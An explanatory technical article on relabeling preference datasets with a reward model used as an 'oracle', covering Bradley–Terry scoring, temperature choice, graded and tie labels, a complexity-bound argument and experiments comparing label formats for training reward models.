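# Relabeling Preference Data with a Reward Model: Graded Labels, Oracle Choice and Out-of-Distribution Errors

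## Preference data, reward models and the meanings of "oracle"

Developers teach language models what people like by training them on comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and tens of thousands of these choices make up a preference dataset. Training on this data, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more likely to give the kind of response that people picked. In relabeling, which happens before this training, researchers keep the prompts and responses but replace or supplement the recorded choices with labels computed from a trained model's scores. They call the scoring model an oracle and treat its scores as correct.

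### A preference pair

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man says he has his first ever date tomorrow, a bike ride to the beach, and asks what to bring and what to do there. A human-written summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. A language model's summary mentions the cycling, includes a request for tips and describes him as nervous and excited. The post is the prompt and the two summaries are the responses. They become a preference pair once a labeler marks one as better.

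The human summary is shorter but a little misleading, because the man had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date. Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. They hired labelers through a freelancing platform and two labeling firms, trained them on that standard and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

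A preference pair is written (x, y1, y2, z), where x is a prompt, y1 and y2 are two responses, and z is a label. A hard label is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. This judgment is relative. As Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response is often not correct, and both responses may be wrong. Labelers may also favor longer responses because they look more helpful, or reward confidence in wrong answers, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

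### From comparisons to scores

A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. It reads a prompt and one response and outputs a score, r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another:

P(response 1 beats response 2) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose the reward model gives the first summary a score of 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that the first summary wins 82% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players'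 ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

The formula assumes that the chance of a labeler choosing the lower-scored option falls toward zero as the gap in scores grows. But a tired labeler can click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The standard loss for language models doesn't include this correction.

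To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair the training minimizes

loss = −z · log sigmoid(r1 − r2) − (1 − z) · log sigmoid(r2 − r1).

With a hard label, one of the two terms is zero. In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if the label favors the first summary and 1.70 if it favors the second. An unexpected label therefore changes the scores much more than an expected one, which matters when the label is wrong. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences. The resulting score is a proxy for quality rather than an absolute measure of it. Its zero point is arbitrary, so Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores to make the human-written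 reference summaries average zero.

Developers train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model. Its method, DPO, applies the loss above to the policy itself. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model, times a constant.

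### Three meanings of "oracle"

"Oracle" first meant a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. A program already computes the true reward in these tasks, so they could replace the human with a "synthetic oracle", a routine that picks the clip with the higher reward, or declares a tie if the rewards are equal. On the robotics tasks, they compared training on 700 human answers with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from the routine. Such an oracle cannot mislabel a pair, because the reward function defines the task.

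For text no such function exists, and "oracle" has come to refer to a share of a population. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines the oracle label of a pair as the probability that a person drawn at random from everyone who uses the language would judge the first response better, and treats each annotator as one such draw. If 70 of every 100 speakers would pick the first summary, the oracle label is 0.70. This number is also correct by definition for the population, but nobody can look it up, and most datasets hold only one or a few draws per pair.

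In the same paper's experiments, the same symbol has a third meaning, the output of a trained scorer. Liu, Pan and colleagues used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, to score both responses in each pair, then divided the difference in scores by a constant called the temperature and applied the sigmoid. The result lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a population share, but nothing in the calculation makes it one.

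The scorer was itself fitted mostly to another model's scores, although the notation presents its output as the opinion of a language community. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) describes the scorer's training dataset, which was assembled from public sources, and lists who judged each part. In the first release (the relabeling study used a later version), another reward model, ArmoRM, judged 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs, or 73%, and GPT-4 judged 8,504. The list credits humans with the remaining 13,930, but for 6,709 of these the preference follows from a rule: a refusal beats an answer if the prompt is harmful and loses to it otherwise.

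*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses separate symbols for the human preference probability and the AI evaluator's probability, and defines bias as any difference between them. The paper is about language models that act as judges, but the same distinction applies to reward models. An oracle in relabeling is always a trained scorer, and how closely it matches a population's preferences has to be measured.

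The term "gold" is also used in nearly opposite ways. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use it for a reward model that serves as an oracle, standing in for humans throughout an experiment as both labeler and judge of the result. In other work on preference data, "gold" labels are those that humans have verified.

### Why researchers relabel

The most obvious reason to use a model instead of human annotators is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while feedback from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. For a dataset of 80,000 pairs, human labels would cost at least $80,000 and AI labels less than $800. A reward model should cost even less to run, because it only scores the two texts and doesn't write out a judgment.

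A fixed reward model is also consistent. It applies one standard to every pair, so its labels avoid the disagreement that arises between different labelers. But its errors tend to be systematic, so more data will not average them out. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias.

Some researchers go further and use a reward model to check existing labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, rescored five open preference datasets with a reward model called FsfairX. In four of them, it gave the recorded choice the higher score only 70–80% of the time. They take this as a sign that many recorded preferences are unreliable, and a second reward model gave similar results. But a disagreement doesn't show whether the label or the score is wrong. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback,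 the labels came from GPT-4, so the disagreement is between two models. And 70–80% is roughly the rate at which Stiennon's labelers and researchers agreed among themselves, on different data. The better evidence for FsfairX comes from a new mixture that Djuhera and colleagues selected from all five datasets using its scores, along with ratings of prompt quality and task type. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. This supports using the reward model as one filter among several, which is a weaker claim than that it provides correct labels.

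Many datasets also lack grades. They record which response won but not by how much, either because annotators never gave that information or because developers discarded it. Meta's Llama team had annotators choose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the team merged the top two levels and discarded the rest when training Llama 3. Lambert describes an 8-point scale in early work at Anthropic that was also reduced to a binary signal. There is some evidence that discarding grades wastes useful information. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports experiments on MultiPref, a dataset with unusually rich annotation, in which agreement among annotators served as a measure of preference strength. Reward models that used this measure scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than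 those trained with plain Bradley–Terry. Annotators' response times, which might also reflect strength, did not help. An oracle can easily supply the missing grades, because the difference between its scores for two responses can serve as a measure of preference strength.

The last reason is experimental control. To test whether five-level labels train a better reward model than hard labels, researchers would want both kinds for the same pairs from the same source. Collecting them from people means paying for every pair twice, and the two rounds would differ in more than format. An oracle supplies both from one set of scores, and Liu, Pan and colleagues derived four kinds of label this way. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which compares methods for choosing which responses to pair, uses a large language model as its labeler for similar reasons. The aim is controlled comparison at scale and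 lower cost, not a full replacement of human judgment.

### Existing pairs and new responses

Relabeling in the strict sense changes only z, not the texts. Liu, Pan and colleagues did this with the Skywork data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on a far larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with 40 million preference pairs from public collections, used human annotators, language models and reward models to check and re-annotate them, and kept 26 million.

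An oracle can also label responses that nobody has judged. Gao and colleagues generated new responses with a policy and used their gold reward model to label the preferred one in 100,000 comparisons. For the Magpie datasets, which make up most of the Skywork collection, a language model wrote five responses to each prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the preference pair.

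Relabeling existing pairs and labeling newly written responses carry different risks. Researchers can compare the oracle's label for an existing pair with the earlier one, but the pair may have been in the oracle's training data, in which case agreement is weak evidence that the oracle is accurate. A newly written response has no earlier label to compare with, and it may come from a model that did not exist when the oracle was trained.

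### Unfamiliar data and two kinds of mislabeling

Data are in-distribution for a model if they resemble its training data, and out-of-distribution if they do not. Data can differ from the training data in topic, length, style or which model wrote the text, and the difference is a matter of degree. In-distribution data need not be in the training set. For example, if researchers set aside a random thousand pairs before training, those pairs are still in-distribution.

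Liu, Zeng and colleagues found a likely case of out-of-distribution error while building the Skywork dataset. ArmoRM often scored responses from Llama 3 8B, a small model, higher than those from two related models with 70 billion parameters. They suspected that ArmoRM was biased, probably because text from the larger models was unlike its training data, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the small model's set and 0.05 from every score in one of the larger models' sets. The correction assumes that stronger models write better responses. They had no human judgments to confirm the bias, and they did not tune the size of the offsets.

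An oracle's label can be wrong in direction or in grade. Suppose the true share of the population that prefers the first of two responses is 0.70. A label of 0.35 is an error of direction, because it ranks the second response higher. A label of 0.98 ranks the responses correctly but turns a moderate preference into near unanimity, which is an error of grade. An error of direction can be numerically small. If the true share is 0.52, a label of 0.48 has the wrong direction but is off by only 0.04.

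Hard labels introduce errors of grade by design. If the response with the higher score always gets a 1, pairs with preference probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. Gao and colleagues, who labeled their comparisons this way, note that it discards the gold model's confidence. The usual measure of a reward model is the percentage of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response preferred in the recorded label, which cannot detect errors of grade.

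## How a score becomes a graded label

Liu, Pan and colleagues made four kinds of label for the Skywork pairs: a continuous probability, a five-level label, a three-level label, and a hard label. All four are derived from the same number.

### One pair, step by step

The researchers divide the oracle's score difference by the temperature T and apply the sigmoid:

z = sigmoid((r1 − r2) / T).

Suppose the first response scores 4 points higher. Without temperature scaling (T = 1), z is 0.982. The study used T = 20/3, or about 6.67, which reduces the difference to 0.6 and z to about 0.646. The label still favors the first response, but only by a little under two to one.

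The simplest choice is to keep 0.646 as the label. For the coarser kinds, the researchers draw the label at random in a way that keeps its average at 0.646. They take the two neighboring levels, a below z and b above it, and assign them with these probabilities:

P(label = b) = (z − a) / (b − a)

P(label = a) = (b − z) / (b − a)

With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, the neighbors of 0.646 are 0.5 and 1. The label is 1 with probability 0.146 / 0.5 ≈ 0.29 and 0.5 otherwise. The table gives the results for all four kinds, including the standard deviation of the label, which measures the noise that the random draw adds.

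| Kind of label | Possible values | Label for this pair | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.646 | 0 |
| Five-level | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 with probability 0.49, otherwise 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Three-level | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 with probability 0.29, otherwise 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Hard | 0, 1 | 1 with probability 0.65, otherwise 0 | 0.48 |

Ordinary rounding would be simpler, but it would distort the data. With three levels, every pair scored between 0.25 and 0.75 would become a tie, and the difference between 0.52 and 0.74 would disappear. Random rounding can mislabel individual pairs, but the labels are correct on average. Liu, Pan and colleagues call the requirement that the average be correct "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses at the weight of a 1,198-pound ox averaged 1,197 pounds. They also prove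 that any labeling rule with the correct average is a mixture of two-point rules like the one above. Using the nearest levels on either side of the score adds the least noise.

Gao and colleagues always gave the win to the response with the higher score, but the hard label in this study is a weighted coin toss. For this pair, the response that the oracle scored lower wins in 35% of tosses. Three-level and five-level labels never favor the lower-scored response, because both neighboring levels are on the same side of 0.5 or one of them is 0.5. Some hard labels therefore reverse the oracle's own ranking, and T determines how many. At T = 1, fewer than 2% of tosses for the same pair would give the reversed label.

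### How the temperature was chosen

Without a temperature, the oracle's probabilities clustered near 1, as one might expect when a model scores pairs it was trained on, so nearly every pair would have had the same grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues argued that real preferences cannot be distributed this way, since people often disagree about which response is better. To see what a realistic spread might be, they plotted the preference strengths in two other datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and found many weak preferences in both. They then set the temperature T so that the labels peaked between about 0.6 and 0.7, a range they treat as slight agreement.

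They also chose this value for a practical reason. One of their experiments varied the proportion of ties in the training data, and for that they wanted about half of all pairs to be ties under the three-level rule. The rule produces a tie with probability 2(1 − z), where z is the label of the higher-scored response, so half the pairs are ties when z averages 0.75. A T of 20/3 came close to meeting both goals.

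Neither goal involves measuring how people would vote on the Skywork pairs. In UltraFeedback, the strengths are differences between scores that GPT-4 assigned. The HelpSteer2 strengths come from people, but they don't measure the share of people who prefer a response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair and chose which response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better", with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded to a whole number from −3 to 3. The results cluster around the middle, with 22% of pairs at 0 and another third at "slightly better".

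Such a strength can differ greatly from a vote share. If three annotators all slightly prefer the same response, the strength is only 1, although the vote is unanimous. If two slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, the average rounds to 0, although two-thirds voted the same way. A dataset full of low strengths is therefore poor evidence that typical vote shares lie between 0.6 and 0.7.

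The experimenters' choice of T thus partly determines the strength of preference in the relabeled data. A response needs a lead of 9.2 points to get a label of 0.8 at T = 20/3, but only 1.4 points at T = 1. Changing T does not change which response has the higher z or which of two pairs has the stronger preference, so the usual accuracy measure cannot detect a bad choice of T.

### What calibration on human votes would need

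Researchers could instead fit T to votes. The standard method is temperature scaling, which *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies to a related problem, combining the labels of many crowdworkers. It finds the T that makes the observed outcomes in a separate calibration set most probable. Because it fits only one number, it needs little data and is unlikely to overfit. For preference pairs, it would minimize

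−Σ [v · log sigmoid(d / T) + (1 − v) · log sigmoid(−d / T)],

where d is the oracle's score difference for a pair and v is the share of voters who chose the first response.

The pairs in the calibration set should be new to the oracle, because its score gaps on pairs it has trained on may be misleadingly large. They should also resemble the pairs to be labeled, and the voters should come from the population whose preferences the labels are meant to represent. One vote per pair is enough to fit T if there are many pairs, since the fit pools pairs with similar score differences. But checking the grades of individual pairs takes several votes on each, which few datasets have. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports this shortage and instead uses repeated votes from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, with the share of votes as the target. That share measures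 the spread of the model's answers, which may be very different from the spread of human opinion.

A single temperature may also be too crude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score can correspond to different probabilities of high quality for a coding question and for creative writing, and that a fit made early in reinforcement learning stops being valid as the policy improves and the distribution of scores shifts. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) instead learns a temperature for each group of annotations that reflect similar values, and averages the temperatures when an annotation belongs to more than one group.

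Even a well-fitted temperature has a limit, as tests of this oracle show. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran it without a temperature on pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The oracle gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.84 when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and still 0.76 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

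Dividing by 20/3 would make the two groups even harder to tell apart, because a probability of 0.84 would become 0.56 and one of 0.76 would become 0.54. The same divisor spreads out the labels on the Skywork data, but in MultiPref it would turn agreed preferences into near ties.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small score gaps reveal the pairs that strongly divide annotators. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5, and the oracle's score gaps gave 0.494. Changing the temperature T can correct how confident an oracle is on average, but it can't raise this figure, because dividing every gap by the same number leaves their order unchanged. A reward model trained on every annotator's vote, which predicted a spread as well as a score, reached 0.615.

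In the same study, more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so most of them can't be dismissed as careless annotation. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53, and which is better depends on the reader. An accurate graded label for such a pair would be close to 0.5.

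### Training on graded labels

The student's loss is the same cross-entropy as before, −z · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − z) · log sigmoid(−d), where d is the student's score difference and z can now take any value from 0 to 1. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training always favors a larger difference. With a graded label, the loss is lowest at d = log(z / (1 − z)). For z = 0.646, that is 0.6, which is the oracle's difference of 4 divided by T. If the student's difference is 2, training reduces it toward 0.6.

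A student that fit the continuous labels perfectly would therefore reproduce the oracle's score differences divided by T. If developers later train a policy against this student, the rewards will be 6.67 times smaller, so an unadjusted penalty for drifting from the starting model will weigh 6.67 times as much relative to the reward.

The loss is also linear in z, so with random rounding any student's expected loss is the same under all four kinds of label. With unlimited data, all four would lead to the same reward model. Any advantage of finer labels, such as the higher accuracy that Liu, Pan and colleagues observed, therefore has to come from lower noise in a limited dataset.

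Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested whether the right grades have to be on the right pairs. They trained small reward models on about 100,000 pairs with soft labels, which they built by mixing the recorded preferences with another model's predictions. In one version each label stayed on its own pair. In another they shuffled the strengths among pairs within each part of the data, without changing which response won. On new pairs, accuracy under either version was within one percentage point of a model trained on hard labels. The average score gap was 90% as large as the hard-label model's with the labels in place, and 82% after shuffling. The grades affected the scores, but whether they were on the right pairs made little difference to accuracy. Good accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an oracle's grades, or the temperature used to produce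 them, are correct.

### Margins, scaling and learned thresholds

Developers have used human ratings of preference strength in other ways. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin, m, from the score difference, so a strong preference requires a wider gap. Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the whole loss by m, which is like showing the model a strongly preferred pair several times. Gunter and colleagues (2024) converted each strength rating into a fixed soft label.

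The table compares the three with a hard label when the first response wins. The last column gives the push, which is how strongly a training step widens a score gap of 1.5. A negative push means the step narrows the gap.

| Method | Loss | Values from strongest to weakest | Push for strongest and weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log sigmoid(d) | None | 0.18 and 0.18 |
| Margin | −log sigmoid(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
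| Scaling | −m · log sigmoid(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 | 0.55 and 0.18 |
| Fixed soft label | −p · log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.13 and −0.17 |

Margins and scaling make strong preferences count for more, but they always push the two scores further apart, and only a soft label can bring them closer together. In the one direct comparison that Wang and colleagues ran from scratch, with a 70-billion-parameter model and 6,766 training pairs, scaling scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the margin and hard-label versions both scored 91.5.

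Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that all of these numbers are guesses. Nobody has a principled reason for counting "much better" three times as much as "slightly better", or for setting a soft label to 0.85 instead of 0.80, and developers have to choose new values whenever the rating scale changes. The paper traces these problems to the lack of any model of how people assign ratings. Hand-set values are still common. For example, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a recent method whose default margins are 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplied by a fixed coefficient.

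The objection applies only in part to the oracle's labels. Liu, Pan and colleagues derive their loss from a model of the ratings in which each label is an unbiased draw from the population's opinion. They criticize earlier models of ties for adding a parameter that has to be tuned, and point out that their own loss adds none. But their labels depend on a tuned T, and their experiment sets the middle levels at 0.2 and 0.8, while their advice for human annotation sets them at 0.25 and 0.75. That advice suggests a way to give such numbers a meaning, which is to define "slightly better" in the annotators' instructions as a response that 75% of people would prefer.

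Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between ratings from the data. Their model divides the line of possible score differences into intervals, one per rating, and trains the boundaries together with the reward model. The probability of a rating is

P(rating) = sigmoid(upper boundary − d) − sigmoid(lower boundary − d).

If the interval for "slightly better" ran from 0.5 to 1.5, for example, a gap of 1 would give that rating a probability of 0.24. For ratings in the middle of the scale, training moves the gap toward the center of the interval. The researchers still set one value by hand, the size of a penalty on large boundaries, which they chose by trying several. Without this penalty, the model could reduce its loss indefinitely by multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same factor.

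This method's gains on the usual benchmarks were uneven. The version with symmetric boundaries had the best average in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training data and benchmark, with one training run each. Its accuracy in predicting how strong a preference is matters more here. On HelpSteer2 test data, with seven possible ratings, it predicted the exact rating for 29.7% of pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. On validation data from a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, the figures were about 55% and 85%.

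The HelpSteer2 figures are less impressive than they look, because the learned boundaries beat always answering "equal", but not by a wide margin. Going by the distribution Wang and colleagues report, that constant answer would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level for about 55%.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a setup closer to relabeling, in which they froze finished reward models and fitted only the boundaries. The best of these models was exactly right for 16.1% of the test pairs and within one level for 48.7%, which is worse than always answering "equal". This suggests that human preference strengths are hard to recover from a finished oracle, since a frozen model did badly even with several adjustable boundaries instead of one temperature.

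However, they fitted the boundaries on the same pairs that the reward models were trained on, which may explain some of the failure. On those pairs, the same model was exactly right for 29.2% and within one level for 77.8%. Fitting the boundaries on held-out pairs might have worked better.

Learned boundaries also cannot replace T when the oracle is the only source of grades, because the method needs human ratings to learn from. If researchers cut an oracle's scores into levels and then trained a student to find the boundaries, the student would at best recover the researchers' own cuts.

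When a human has already chosen between two responses, another option is to keep that choice and add the oracle's score gap as extra information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops two ways to do this in DPO, where the student is the policy itself. The first uses the gap as each pair's margin. If the oracle scores the rejected response higher, the margin becomes negative, which weakens the human label without reversing it. The second adds a penalty for the squared difference between the policy's implied score gap and the oracle's. Each method has a setting for how much to trust the oracle's scores. Viano and colleagues tried five values on one language model and reused the best for two others of similar size.

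## Whether graded labels train a better reward model

An oracle can produce graded labels with no extra work, but they are only worth using if students learn more from them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues relabeled the Skywork pairs, supports finer labels with a proof and an experiment. The proof relies on one assumption about the labels. The experiment found a clear difference, but its hard labels were far noisier than they had to be.

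### The assumption

For each pair, the label must equal the true preference probability on average. If p is the share of the population that prefers the first response, then

E[z | x, y1, y2] = p.

No single label has to be accurate. Hard labels from randomly drawn people satisfy the assumption because a share p of those people will answer 1.

Random sampling alone does not make graded labels average to the true share of people who prefer a response. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer the first response and 30% slightly prefer the second. If the dataset records these answers as 0.75 and 0.25, the average label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, although the true share is 0.70. The two differ because each person reports the strength of their own preference. They would match if people instead estimated how many others would agree with them, and if their errors canceled out as the errors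 in Galton's contest did.

The experiment satisfies the assumption by construction, because the oracle's temperature-scaled probability replaces p and random rounding preserves its average. The results therefore can't show whether human grades satisfy the assumption.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses the same oracle on the same data but adjusts its probabilities with histogram binning to correct for possible overconfidence. This method groups pairs with similar predicted probabilities and replaces the predictions in each group with the observed frequency. This gives the labels an empirical basis that T = 20/3 lacks. But the oracle had trained on these pairs, so it may agree with their recorded labels more often than it would with new votes.

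### Equal loss on average

Under this assumption, every label scale gives the same expected loss because cross-entropy is linear in the label. For the earlier pair, with p = 0.646, and a student whose score difference d is 1, a label of 1 gives a loss of 0.31 and a label of 0 gives 1.31. Hard labels are 1 in 64.6% of draws, so the loss averages 0.67. The continuous label gives 0.67 every time. Three-level labels give 0.31 in 29% of draws and 0.81 in the rest, again averaging 0.67.

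The scales differ only in how widely individual labels scatter around p, and a student trained on a limited dataset may fit that scatter.

### Why finer labels leave less noise to fit

Liu and colleagues measure this risk with Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class of models can fit random noise. To compute it, assign each of the n training pairs a random sign ε, either +1 or −1. Then find the model whose losses line up best with the signs, with high losses where the sign is + and low losses where it is −. In symbols, find the model that maximizes

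S(model, labels) = (1/n) · Σ εᵢ · lossᵢ.

The complexity is the average of this maximum over many draws of the signs and the data. The signs are random, so a class that matches them well could also match noise in the labels. A standard theorem uses the complexity to bound how much worse a model can do on new pairs from the same distribution than on its training pairs.

The study's main theorem states that finer labels never have a higher complexity than coarser ones. It applies when random rounding of the finer labels produces the coarser ones, for example when 0.8 becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The proof takes three steps:

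1. Fix a model and a set of signs. Because the loss is linear in the label, S under the fine label equals the average of S over all the ways the rounding could turn out.
2. Now choose the best model. With fine labels, a single model has to serve for the average of all the roundings. With coarse labels, a different model can be chosen for each rounding, after seeing it. The second maximum is at least as large on average:
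   max E[S(model, coarse)] ≤ E[max S(model, coarse)].
   This is Jensen's inequality, which applies because taking a maximum is a convex operation.
3. Average both sides over the signs and the data. The left side becomes the complexity with fine labels and the right side the complexity with coarse labels.

A small example shows where the improvement can come from. Suppose there is one pair with p = 0.646 and only two possible models, with score differences of 1 and −1. The complexity, which is half the average gap between the two models' losses, is 0.5 with hard labels and exactly 0.146 with continuous, five-level or three-level labels. The whole improvement here comes from ruling out labels that favor the lower-scored response. With a richer class of models, finer grades can reduce the complexity further.

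The theorem compares upper bounds on error, so it doesn't guarantee that a student will gain accuracy or predict the size of any gain. It also compares only labels with the same average. An oracle's label and a person's label for the same pair usually have different averages, so the theorem can't be used to rank them.

Liu and colleagues draw a related distinction when they apply their theory to knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model. The student can train on the original labels, on the teacher's probabilities, or on hard labels sampled from those probabilities. The probabilities and the sampled labels both contain the teacher's errors, and sampling adds noise. Under their theorem, the probabilities are better training labels than the sampled ones. Whether either is better than the original labels depends on how wrong the teacher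 is.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers used the oracle Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 to relabel the roughly 77,000 pairs in Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. They trained two much smaller students, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, on each of the four kinds of label and repeated every run five times. They tested the students on held-out pairs from the same collection and, for out-of-distribution performance, on RewardBench.

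The largest differences appeared out of distribution:

| Student | Accuracy with continuous labels | Accuracy with hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.819 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.870 | 0.824 |

Hard labels raised the Llama student's error rate from 18.1% to 23.3% and the Gemma student's from 13.0% to 17.6%, increases of about a third. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection barely changed.

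This pattern fits the theory less well than the large out-of-distribution benefit on RewardBench might suggest, because the bound applies only to new pairs from the training distribution, where the benefit was small. Perhaps the collection has enough similar pairs to average out the noise on familiar text, while on unfamiliar text the student's score differences are less reliable and a little noise can reverse them. The experiment does not test this explanation.

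### Training on ties

Many developers throw out pairs that annotators call a tie. Liu and colleagues used the three-level labels to test whether ties are useful, varying the share of ties in the training data.

Training on ties alone failed, as expected from the loss function. With a label of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a model can fit such a dataset perfectly by giving every response the same score, without learning which responses are better. Ties can still help when mixed with other pairs, because they keep the student from exaggerating small differences. The study found that some proportion of ties improved the reward model, but the gains were uneven. This supports keeping ties in a dataset but doesn't establish how many to include.

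Every pair that isn't a tie in this experiment favors the response that the oracle scored higher, because three-level rounding can't move a label across 0.5. In that respect, these labels are cleaner than the hard labels in the main experiment. Pairs with stronger oracle preferences are also less likely to become ties. A pair with an oracle label of 0.646 is labeled a non-tie in 29% of draws, compared with 90% for a pair at 0.95. Changing the share of ties therefore also changes which pairs the student learns from.

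### What the hard-label comparison measures

Each hard label in the main experiment was sampled at random, using the oracle's continuous label as the probability. The temperature put the average label of the higher-scored response near 0.75, so about a quarter of the hard labels reversed the oracle's ranking. The students trained on continuous labels had no such reversals in their data.

The gap of about five points on RewardBench therefore shows that removing this sampling noise helps. It doesn't show that relabeling is better than keeping the original labels, because no student in the comparison trained on them. It also doesn't separate the benefit of graded labels from the harm of reversed ones. Someone using an oracle to make hard labels would always mark the higher-scored response as the winner, as Gao and colleagues did.

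Sampling the labels makes sense, however, because Liu and colleagues were asking what format human feedback should take. A person who picks one of two responses is a single draw from a divided population, so if 35% of people prefer the second response, 35% of single votes will go to it. The sampled labels imitate such a dataset. For the pair at 0.646, an average of about ten hard votes would be as precise as a single five-level label.

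That advantage depends on annotators' grades already being centered on the population share. Continuous labels require even more, since they correspond to an annotator who knows the share exactly. The experiment measures how much accuracy ideal graded feedback would add over single votes if the oracle's flattened probabilities were the truth. It doesn't show whether researchers should replace the labels they already have.

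To find out, they would need to train the same students on the same pairs with several other kinds of label:

| Labels to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Original labels and hard labels that always favor the higher-scored response | Whether the oracle picks the better response more reliably |
| Unsampled hard labels and continuous labels from the same oracle | Whether grades help once no labels are reversed |
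| Continuous labels and the same labels with their strengths shuffled among pairs | Whether the grades have to be on the right pairs |
| Continuous labels and sampled hard labels | The cost of sampling noise, which the 2024 study measured |

The test pairs should have fresh human labels. If the test labels come from a model, or from data also used to build the oracle, reward models trained on the oracle's labels may do well simply because they share its errors.

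### Unsampled labels in RM-Distiller

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this missing control. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the student on 10,000 examples from the same Skywork collection. Their teachers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, are general language models that rate responses from 1 to 10. To make a soft label, they applied the sigmoid to the difference between the two responses' ratings without dividing it by a temperature, so a one-point lead gives 0.73 and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

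In one set of experiments, they kept only the Skywork prompts, had four small models write new responses, and compared several ways of using a teacher's judgment. In another, they kept the original pairs where the teacher agreed with the recorded choice. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

| Training data and labels | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| New responses, teacher's hard labels | 70.3 | 71.8 |
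| New responses, teacher's soft labels | 71.6 | 72.5 |
| New responses, regression on the teacher's score differences | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| Skywork pairs, original hard labels | 73.8 | 73.8 |
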